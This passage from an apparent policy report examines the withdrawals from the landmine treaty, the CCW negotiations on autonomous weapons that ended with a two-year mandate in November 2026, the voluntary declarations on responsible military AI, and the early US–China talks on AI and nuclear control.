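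In three of the five countries, politicians restored the mines even though military commanders had recently said they could manage without them. In January 2024 the head of Latvia's armed forces said that mines did little against armoured units, that soldiers had to watch minefields around the clock, and that other weapons were more effective. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. The naval treaties, by contrast, went ahead when politicians overruled admirals who wanted more ships.

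The generals may have changed their minds, but outsiders cannot check because Finland's government did not publish the review it completed in March 2025. The war in Ukraine had also shown that minefields could stop a modern army, and Trump's return to office had made American protection less certain. The ministers may have wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would use any weapon available.

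The treaty's exit clause also gave them a reason to act early. A withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war by then remains bound until the war ends. A government that thinks it may need mines in a future war therefore has to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that the country faced no immediate military threat.

Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the war with Russia ended, arguing that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines considers this unlawful because the treaty applies in war as well as in peace. The Monitor has also found that Ukraine is using antipersonnel mines and that volunteers there are 3D-printing some to be dropped from drones.

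Manufacturers as well as defence ministries support new production. Finland plans to buy a million Finnish-made mines for €100 million, according to Militarnyi's *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (2026). In Poland, the manufacturer BELMA wants to produce millions of mines, as Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports.

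The campaign collected over 80,000 signatures against the withdrawals, and 101 Nobel laureates expressed alarm. In October 2026 opponents of the Finnish and Polish mine purchases wrote to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers (Perttula 2026, *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*). None of the five governments changed course. The campaign had succeeded in the 1990s by getting foreign ministers to treat mines as a humanitarian problem, but by 2025 defence ministers were leading the debate in these countries, and most legislators agreed with them.

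### Lasting restraint or fair-weather promise?

This history may show that a treaty can change how states behave for decades even if the great powers don't join. Most producers have stopped making these mines, including some outside the treaty, and for 25 years researchers could not prove that any state had sent them to another. But it may also show that such a treaty lasts only until its members feel threatened. The votes in the five parliaments, Ukraine's suspension and the American transfers support this second reading.

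But a threat alone does not explain who left. Norway also borders Russia, and it has stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals. The five countries that left had stayed in for three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They were members for 13 to 22 years, about as long as the limits on battleships lasted, or the INF Treaty's ban before Russia broke it.

The great powers showed less restraint when they had a use for mines. The United States had stopped exporting them before the treaty existed, but resumed when Ukraine needed them. Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine. During the years of the ban it also developed new types, such as the POM-3, a rocket-scattered mine that senses footsteps through the ground. The treaty did almost nothing to restrain Russia's army, which its most exposed members feared, and it is hard to see why they would have kept to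 it indefinitely.

Still, the states now leaving lost little by joining when they did. The Latvian and Finnish forces used the time to develop other ways of stopping an attack, and Finland can now replace the million mines it destroyed for much less than the price of two modern fighter jets. Land cleared of mines in countries such as Croatia will stay safe even if more members leave.

### Landmines and autonomous weapons

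A landmine is a crude version of an autonomous weapon. A soldier lays it and leaves, and whoever comes near sets it off. The Ottawa treaty does not ban a mine that a soldier sets off by remote control. South Korea makes Claymore mines, which spray metal fragments in one direction. The treaty would allow them if a soldier fired them but not if a tripwire did. A rule requiring a person to approve each attack would draw a similar line between autonomous drones and piloted ones.

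Such a line is hard to police, because a soldier can add a tripwire to a Claymore, and an engineer can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one by changing its software. Better sensors also complicate the moral argument. The POM-3's designers claimed in 2015 that it could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps. If that were true, the mine would be less indiscriminate, but it would still kill without a person deciding to.

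Scharre and Lamberth summarise the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's list of factors that help or hinder a weapons ban. Several of them favour a ban on mines much more than one on autonomous weapons:

| | Antipersonnel mines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | Well documented, often decades after a war | Less documented, and supporters say precision could reduce it |
| Military value | Useful, but many armies managed without them | High in the view of the leading powers, and still growing |
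| Clarity of the ban | One type of device, defined by what sets it off | States disagree about how much human control is enough |
| Existing rules | The CCW already restricted mines | No treaty specifically on these weapons |

Crootof also says public campaigns may help, but calls them "far from decisive". Campaigners against mines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons have mostly had to warn about future victims. That may change as armies use more of these weapons.

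The biggest difference from autonomous weapons is that a country could benefit from joining the landmine ban alone. Cambodia or Croatia could make its own fields safer by clearing them, whatever the United States or Russia did. A country that gives up autonomous weapons gets no such benefit and may face an enemy that still has them. Negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in another forum, as some campaigners propose, would remove the veto that held up the landmine ban in Geneva. But the states with vetoes are also the main builders of these weapons, and they could stay out of the new treaty as they stayed out of the Ottawa treaty.

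## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose earlier limits on landmines were only partial. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years writing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be legally binding. About a hundred states had wanted binding rules. Russia and the United States did not, and either could block them because the CCW makes decisions by consensus.

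### How one state can stop a protocol

The 1980 CCW is a framework treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. Its 128 parties adopt protocols by consensus, but each one binds only the governments that choose to join it. Russia could therefore let others write a protocol on autonomous weapons and stay out of it, as it stayed out of the Ottawa treaty on mines. But a protocol with a hundred members would give other governments an agreed standard for judging Russian weapons, which is probably one reason Russia prefers to block the text.

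The fifth and latest protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his newsletter gives a detailed account of the closed meetings in November.

### Thirteen years of preparation

In 2013 the parties called for an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend, to continue the work. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, none of which required a state to give up a weapon. One affirms that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Another makes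 people responsible for decisions to use them.

Argentina, the Philippines and 12 other governments submitted a draft protocol in 2023 (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). That November the CCW's parties gave the experts a weaker task, which was to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument that every party could accept, and left open what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). A Dutch ambassador called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech on the government website Netherlands and You. It let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text, because neither side had to concede whether the text would become one.

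By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's working draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups formed in 2012. In a paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, published by the United Nations (2025), the draft was described as a sufficient basis for finishing the task. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported that the meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate. States at the meeting gave the experts ten days of talks in 2026.

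### Banning some weapons and restricting others

Many governments favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ban would cover weapons that soldiers cannot use lawfully, such as those whose targets the user cannot predict. The restrictions would limit what the other weapons may attack and how widely and how long they may search, and would require that a person be able to intervene. A warship could keep a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, because the gun attacks only objects close to the ship while the crew watches.

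The effect of such a treaty depends on which weapons it bans. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, has sought a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. This would include a drone that hunts infantry by itself. In a 2018 paper, China proposed a far narrower definition, covering only weapons that are lethal, act without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and teach themselves abilities that people did not expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so banning it would barely restrict them.

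### The September report

The experts had until 4 September 2026 to finish their set of elements. The day before the deadline, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had removed one disputed paragraph. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland called the rest a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that more cuts could endanger the whole text. France noted that the text was not a treaty and said it could live with it.

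*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that most governments supported the draft, but the United States and Russia still wanted changes and deletions. Washington formally asked at least six countries to support its position, and one diplomat took this as a sign that Washington wanted an agreed text. The group did adopt a report. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) relays a Washington Post investigation, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks, which found that the two countries had removed provisions on ethics and oversight.

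These deletions matter beyond September because the most ambitious formal proposal for the November conference would have built a treaty on the weakened report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made that proposal.

### What governments wanted in November

The seven states asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). They did not list any weapons to ban. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, proposed 30 days spread over two years.

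Six days later a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. An instrument need not be legally binding, so a vote for one is not necessarily a vote for a treaty, though campaigners often cite the majority that way. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a better measure of support for a treaty, although the legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as supporting or being open to negotiating one.

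The United States wanted non-binding guidelines and proposed a five-year mandate for talks on them, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. India and Turkey also prefer guidelines. In December 2023 the United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked for a report on governments' views. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened in the six months before September 2026.

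Konstantin Vorontsov, an arms control official in the Russian foreign ministry, set out Moscow's view on the opening day. According to the Russian state broadcaster RT, he did not think the time had come for bans or restrictions beyond existing law, but he wanted a new mandate for the expert group, provided it took account of every party's position.

China has avoided firm commitments on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It abstained on the 2023 resolution and was not among the five states that voted against the 2026 one. The main press accounts of the November conference blame Russia and the United States for weakening the text, and do not mention China. China may not have needed to object while others were doing so.

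Britain, France and Germany proposed negotiations on an instrument whose legal status would stay open, according to a Human Rights Watch campaigner quoted by Reuters. That description fits what France said in September.

| | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-state group | Binding protocol | One year |
| Schialer's draft | Protocol | Two years |
| Britain, France and Germany | Instrument, legal status open | – |
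| United States | Non-binding text | Five years |
| Russia | No new bans or restrictions for now | – |
| Agreed on 21 November | Instrument, legal status open | Two years |

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States argue mainly that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, or that are expected to cause excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. Commanders must also take precautions. These duties apply to every weapon, so using one that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is already illegal. In a 2018 paper, the United States added that autonomy could spare civilians by making attacks more precise. According to Jurist, a 2024 Russian paper argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

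The ICRC replies that the law does not sufficiently address the risks of autonomy. The rule on excessive harm requires a judgement about a specific attack, but a commander who releases a drone to search for hours cannot know who will be near the target when the drone strikes. Existing law sets no limit on how long the search may last and no standard for how well the commander must understand the software. Military lawyers can derive answers from the general rules, but those in different armies are likely to disagree.

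The argument that existing law is sufficient is also not enough to justify refusing to negotiate. If existing law settled everything, the states making this argument would lose little by accepting a protocol that restated it. In November the treaty's supporters offered to "specify" and "codify" existing law and to add new rules only where appropriate, but Russia still refused to negotiate. Russia could reasonably fear that the drafters would add new duties in the name of codifying old ones, since many of them openly wanted new prohibitions.

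### The final week

Løvold predicted in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that the conference would begin with a quarrel over whether observers could speak. It did, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline. But by Thursday evening the main parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the changes that followed:

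| | Task | Result | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | Draft protocol | – |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | "Protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Mainly clarify or codify existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | "Framework protocol" | Specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
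| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | No mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework. During the night, supporters of a treaty proposed an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then a version without that presumption. By 2 a.m. they had given up any reference to binding force. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were dropped.

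Løvold wanted a treaty, so his account needs checking against others. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, confirms that Russia repeatedly objected on Friday and that the draft had already put off binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, also includes the final verb. Løvold is the only source for the exact order of the changes during the night.

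Supporters gave way because many of them feared having no agreement at all. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". Russia also wanted a new mandate, which gave the majority some leverage, but using it would have risked ending the talks.

### What the new mandate allows

The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, also defended the decision.

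The mandate goes further than the 2023 version in one respect, because the experts must now write an instrument rather than only elements of one. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the struggle over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified that the result would be a convention. Deleting "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was more serious, because opponents can now offer a list of good practices and claim that the group has done its job.

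Løvold writes that Russia and the United States got what they sought, including a veto over any later move to binding rules. But the United States wanted five years and a guarantee that the result would be non-binding, and it got neither. Both countries would also have had the veto under Schialer's plan, because the parties can adopt a protocol only by consensus. With a mandate to negotiate a protocol, they could still have refused one in 2028, though it would have been more embarrassing.

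### Campaigners, delegations and arms companies

Stop Killer Robots had called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", but the states accepted such a mandate. The campaign has helped to keep a large majority in favour of binding rules, but it has no similar influence in Moscow or Washington. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a poll in October in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. However, expressing support in a poll takes little effort, and the result does not show that voters would punish a government for blocking a treaty.

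The ICRC has a more formal standing than the campaigners because states have given it a role in upholding the laws of war. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the middle of the conference, warned governments to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. After the conference, the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Its lawyers have helped shape the two-tier approach but cannot vote.

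Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had insisted he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold reports their suspicion that this was a two-level game, in which a negotiator points to limits set at home to win concessions abroad. This is hearsay, but the claim about instructions could be both true and tactical. Moscow had received Schialer's draft four weeks earlier, long enough to send new instructions if it wanted to, and Vorontsov's public statement was just as restrictive.

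There is little evidence that arms companies influenced the result. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that a minority of states were acting for "tech bosses and arms profiteers", but its report includes no evidence for this. The main accounts of the conference name no company that lobbied a delegation. Such lobbying can stay hidden for some time, as the shipbuilders' payments to William Shearer did after the 1927 naval talks. Still, the American and Russian governments had strong reasons of their own. The Pentagon wanted drones in very large numbers, and Russia was fighting a war in which both sides used them.

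### The ban on blinding lasers

The consensus rule has not always prevented a ban. In October 1995, at a review conference in Vienna, the CCW's parties adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently and forbids states to transfer them to anyone. Sweden and the ICRC had sought a ban since the 1980s, and the United States had resisted until shortly before the conference.

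Some blinding lasers were close to use. The US Army had ordered a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that October. A Chinese state company was marketing a portable laser that could injure eyes. The protocol took effect in 1998, and researchers have not documented any widespread use of blinding lasers in war since.

International law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether blinding a soldier counted. The protocol on blinding lasers settled that question for those weapons, which is a good argument against the claim that general rules make a specific one pointless.

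The protocol on blinding laser weapons is a poor precedent for a broad ban on autonomous weapons. It allows lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident, so armies gave up one use of a technology and kept the rest. The same review conference could agree only on partial limits for mines, which many armies relied on. Both negotiations had the same forum and decision rule, so the difference in military value is the most likely explanation for the different results. A comparable ban on autonomous weapons would have to be limited to a type that the leading powers can do without. The ICRC's proposal to ban all those that target people goes much further.

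### Who gains from two more years

The November mandate does not buy time, because it does not require any party to stop building, selling or using any weapon while the experts write. Neither the 2019 principles nor the September report imposed a ban. After 13 years of talks, there is still no limit in place, so no one can measure how long one would last.

Over those years the governments have agreed on some shared language about law and human responsibility, while several of them have built the weapons. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, but activists told the Associated Press that drones that choose their own targets have so far appeared in only a few instances. A ban in 2026 would have come before most armies relied on such drones. By 2028 that may no longer be true, since the Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work during the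 first year of the mandate. China also gains time to develop its systems, and because other countries object, it does not have to defend that choice.

Supporters of a treaty could gain if a different American government took a softer line, but the experts are due to finish in 2028, when the present administration will probably still be instructing the American delegation. The five years Washington requested would have run into the next president's term. A new president might change little anyway, because Joe Biden's administration also opposed a binding treaty, though it voted for the 2023 resolution.

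Løvold and other campaigners want governments to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines. In the General Assembly, 163 votes would be far more than enough to start talks. But the main builders of these weapons could stay out, and many governments in the majority still hope they will join. The new mandate gives those governments a reason to wait until 2028 before trying another forum. This delay may be the mandate's largest practical effect, and it suits the states that do not want a treaty.

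## Voluntary declarations on responsible military AI

The Geneva talks concern only weapons, and a single government can block their result. Political declarations are easier to conclude because a government that dislikes the wording can decline to sign without stopping the others. Since 2023, two initiatives have produced such declarations on military AI. One is the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. The other, led by the United States, produced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers uses from weapons to payroll software. The United States unveiled this declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, and released the final wording that November.

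### Who signed and who did not

| | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, final text, November 2023 | 32 at first, 54 by March 2024, 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No | No |

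RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, gives the totals for the first two summits. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 countries.

China refused the Seoul text mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. President Xi Jinping accepted a similar principle in a statement with President Joe Biden two months later, so China may have objected less to the principle than to the setting. The 2026 text omitted the nuclear point, but China still did not sign. Its delegate in Spain, Li Chijiang, said that weapons must remain under human control and that the United Nations should help make the rules. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military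 AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an unofficial explanation from a Beijing Daily reporter, who thought China found the principles vague and feared that they would lock in the lead of the countries ahead in military AI.

The closest thing to an official American explanation for not signing in Spain is a statement about a different text, a UN resolution on military AI. The United States voted against that resolution in late 2025, having supported a similar one the year before. In its *Explanation of vote*, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but it also welcomed talks with other countries outside the UN. The REAIM summits are such talks, so objections to the UN can't explain why Washington declined to sign. Its general distaste for international rules explains it better.

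Russia stayed away from the Spanish summit and has endorsed none of these texts. In Geneva it argues that existing law is enough.

Many smaller states among the 85 that attended in Spain also did not sign. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments wary of joint statements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which were leaving the landmine treaty that winter, did not sign. Finland, which was also leaving the treaty, did sign, as did Ukraine, so fear of Russia alone does not explain which states sign.

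### The ten measures, one by one

The Political Declaration has ten measures, labelled A to J. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop it, and the military lawyer Chris Jenks explain each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). They trace several measures to earlier Pentagon policy, and others closely follow the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The last two columns below are inferences from the wording.

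| Endorsing states should | Earlier US policy | What it could stop | What other states can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Have their armed forces adopt these principles | 2020 principles | Nothing by itself | Any published policy |
| B. Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep uses lawful | Law of war programme | Uses that are already illegal | Review rules, seldom the reviews |
| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | Fielding such systems without senior oversight | The rules, seldom the decisions |
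| D. Minimise unintended bias | 2020 principles | Nothing definite | Almost nothing |
| E. Ensure that staff take appropriate care | 2020 principles | Nothing definite | Almost nothing |
| F. Make methods, data and records open to audit by their own defence staff | 2020 principles | Systems that the armed forces cannot audit | Almost nothing |
| G. Train users to know a system's limits and not to over-trust it | Training rules for autonomous weapons | Use by untrained staff | Some training manuals |
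| H. Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | 2020 principles | Open-ended systems | Stated uses, if published |
| I. Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | 2020 principles | Use of untested systems | Some test reports |
| J. Build in safeguards, such as a way to switch a system off | 2020 principles | Systems without safeguards | Almost nothing |

None of the ten measures requires endorsers to give up a specific weapon. A government would have to cancel a project only if it had no tests, no safeguards or no defined purpose, and few armies want such a project. Six of the measures use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and each government decides what it means. The February 2023 version included a more specific provision that would have kept AI out of the use of nuclear weapons, as DefenseScoop reported at the time, but the final text omits it. The United States, Britain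 and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the provision would have required nothing new of them.

Measures F and H are stricter than they look. They suit software built for one task, such as finding vehicles in drone video. A general-purpose chatbot has no well-defined use unless the army specifies one, and the company that sells it might not let the army audit the training data. An endorser that took both measures literally would have to change how it buys commercial AI, but most will probably interpret them more loosely.

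The declaration adds more for some endorsers than for others. It added almost nothing for the United States. NATO members already had shared principles, including one on bias that is nearly the same as measure D. A government with no policy on military AI would have more to do, such as setting up legal reviews and training courses, but many such governments had few AI systems to restrain.

Verification is the weakest part of the declaration. Steene and Jenks stress that measure F gives no one outside the endorsing state's own defence establishment access to records. This avoids the trade-off between transparency and security by giving up transparency. For example, US officials attributed the strike on the school in Minab partly to overreliance on AI, which measure G is meant to prevent, but other endorsers have no right to see the records and judge for themselves.

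The endorsers also promised to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures and to keep meeting to discuss them. Outsiders can check these commitments more easily than the measures themselves.

### What followed endorsement

In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first plenary meeting, and the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped after Donald Trump took office in January 2025, about ten months later, Just Security reports.

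Some endorsers have since written their own rules. Britain's defence ministry issued a directive on dependable AI in November 2024, and Japan's defence ministry published guidelines in June 2025 that require legal and technical reviews of high-risk AI in new equipment. Both are the kind of change the declaration asked for, but it may not have caused either. The British directive implements principles that the ministry announced in 2022, before the declaration, and a government already planning such rules loses nothing by endorsing a text that recommends them. Evidence that an army changed a weapon's design, a test or a training course because of the declaration would be stronger. Armies rarely explain such decisions in public, so the effect could be larger than outsiders can see.

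The United States no longer promotes the declaration or runs the dialogue, though it does not appear to have formally withdrawn. Its January 2026 military AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, according to Just Security, and sets no limit on the use of AI beyond "any lawful use". This is in tension with measure H, although the Pentagon could still define narrower uses for each system.

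The administration has not disowned the older domestic policies in the same way. When it explained its UN vote in 2025, it boasted that the Pentagon had been the first military to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for AI, but it did not mention the declaration that came from those policies. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) also omitted the declaration, though it claimed that the country sets "the global gold standard" for responsible military AI.

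### More practical advice, fewer signatures

The organisers of the Spanish summit wanted to turn general principles into practice. The resulting text, *REAIM Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), recommends that armed forces keep audit trails, report incidents, limit each system to the uses for which they have tested it, and appoint an official responsible for AI. It also says that decision-support software should not replace human judgement.

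Its advice on relations between states is more cautious. Governments could share their methods for legal reviews and arrange visits to one another's facilities, but only "where consistent with national security". They could also "consider" ways to communicate in a crisis. A government can endorse the text without doing any of this. Visits and crisis contacts might reduce the risk of accidental war, which none of the ten measures in the Political Declaration addresses directly.

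An independent commission set up after the first summit had made five main proposals. RSIS notes that the Spanish text left out three of them: a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts.

Even so, fewer states signed than in Seoul. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. This supports the sceptics, since states seem to have lost interest as the advice became more specific. But the United States had also changed its position since Seoul, and relations with its allies had worsened. The available accounts cite both the more specific advice and these political changes, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

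The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the governments' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The Spanish text does little to solve it because it gives governments no way to check an adversary's compliance or penalise violations.

### Who wrote the texts

Officials in the Pentagon and the State Department developed the Political Declaration with help from allies. Because it largely restated the Pentagon's own rules, the armed services had little reason to resist it. It also needed no Senate vote, so Biden did not have to make concessions to win senators' support, as Barack Obama did for New START. This made the declaration easy to adopt but also easy to drop, since no senator had staked a reputation on it and no military programme depended on it.

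The summits also involve people from outside government. Companies, academics and civil society groups took part in the 2026 meeting in Spain, according to Revista Española de Defensa (2026), the magazine of Spain's defence ministry, which helped to organise the event. Some of these participants know how the systems work, but some of them also sell the systems. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that companies could gain too much influence over international talks on military AI. The main accounts of the Spanish summit do not identify any company that changed the wording of the text. Companies had little reason to try, since the text mostly invites them to cooperate and imposes no duties on them.

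### Groundwork for rules or a substitute for them?

Supporters of the declarations value the contacts they bring more than the promises. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, call the summits a bridge between diplomats, who mostly discuss restrictions, and armed forces, which are already adopting AI with haphazard policies or none. They want the summits to take over from the Political Declaration's meetings in helping less experienced countries. Michael Horowitz worked on these policies at the Pentagon under Biden, so he is partly defending his own work. In an essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre, Peter Quaranto similarly argues that states unwilling to accept a treaty can still take voluntary steps to avoid disasters that none of them wants.

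The contacts have produced at least one lasting result. After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the issue of military AI to the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution led to a report by the secretary-general, and their second, in 2025, passed by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). The second resolution set up the first UN meeting devoted to military AI as a whole, in June 2026. In October the UN was preparing another initiative on military AI, according to ABC News (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). None of these steps limits any weapon, and Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend the June meeting.

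States also appear to share a vocabulary. When the secretary-general asked for views on military AI, states called for well-defined uses, less bias, and systems whose decisions people can trace. The Political Declaration contains the same ideas, though the Pentagon and NATO had used them earlier. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 that had sent views on autonomous weapons the year before, which suggests that many governments still had little to say about military AI.

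Critics fear that voluntary texts take the place of a treaty, and the timing in 2023 gave them good reason. The United States presented its declaration of non-binding practices in The Hague just before a round of the Geneva talks, while telling Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiating a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) describes the declaration as a positive signal but an inadequate answer to the danger. Some governments also told the UN that initiatives outside it could split the discussion and weaken efforts open to every state.

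Later events do not support the claim that the declaration was the obstacle to a treaty. American opposition to binding rules hardened after Washington stopped promoting the declaration. Other governments have endorsed voluntary texts without giving up on a treaty. Of the seven states that asked in 2026 for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, four (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) also endorsed the Spanish text. The declaration did give Washington something to offer in 2023 instead of a flat refusal, which may have made it politically easier to refuse a treaty. But a government that was later willing to refuse outright is unlikely to have signed a treaty just because it had no alternative to offer.

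Treaty talks on autonomous weapons may now take diplomats' time away from the voluntary process, rather than the reverse. Before the Spanish summit, Just Security predicted that if the Geneva talks failed to produce a full mandate to negotiate, campaigners would press for treaty talks in the General Assembly, and states would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI in general. The Geneva talks did not produce that mandate in November. Kenya is due to host the next REAIM summit in April 2027, and governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons may have little time left for voluntary guidance on other military uses of AI.

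## Talks between the United States and China on AI

In September 2024, China did not endorse the Seoul summit's text on military AI, which called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed on much the same point. In 2026, their governments began a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a communication channel for incidents, but they have not published any agreement that limits weapons.

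### The Lima statement

According to the White House account of the meeting, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account made the same points. Neither leader signed a document, so this political declaration consisted only of the two governments' published accounts.

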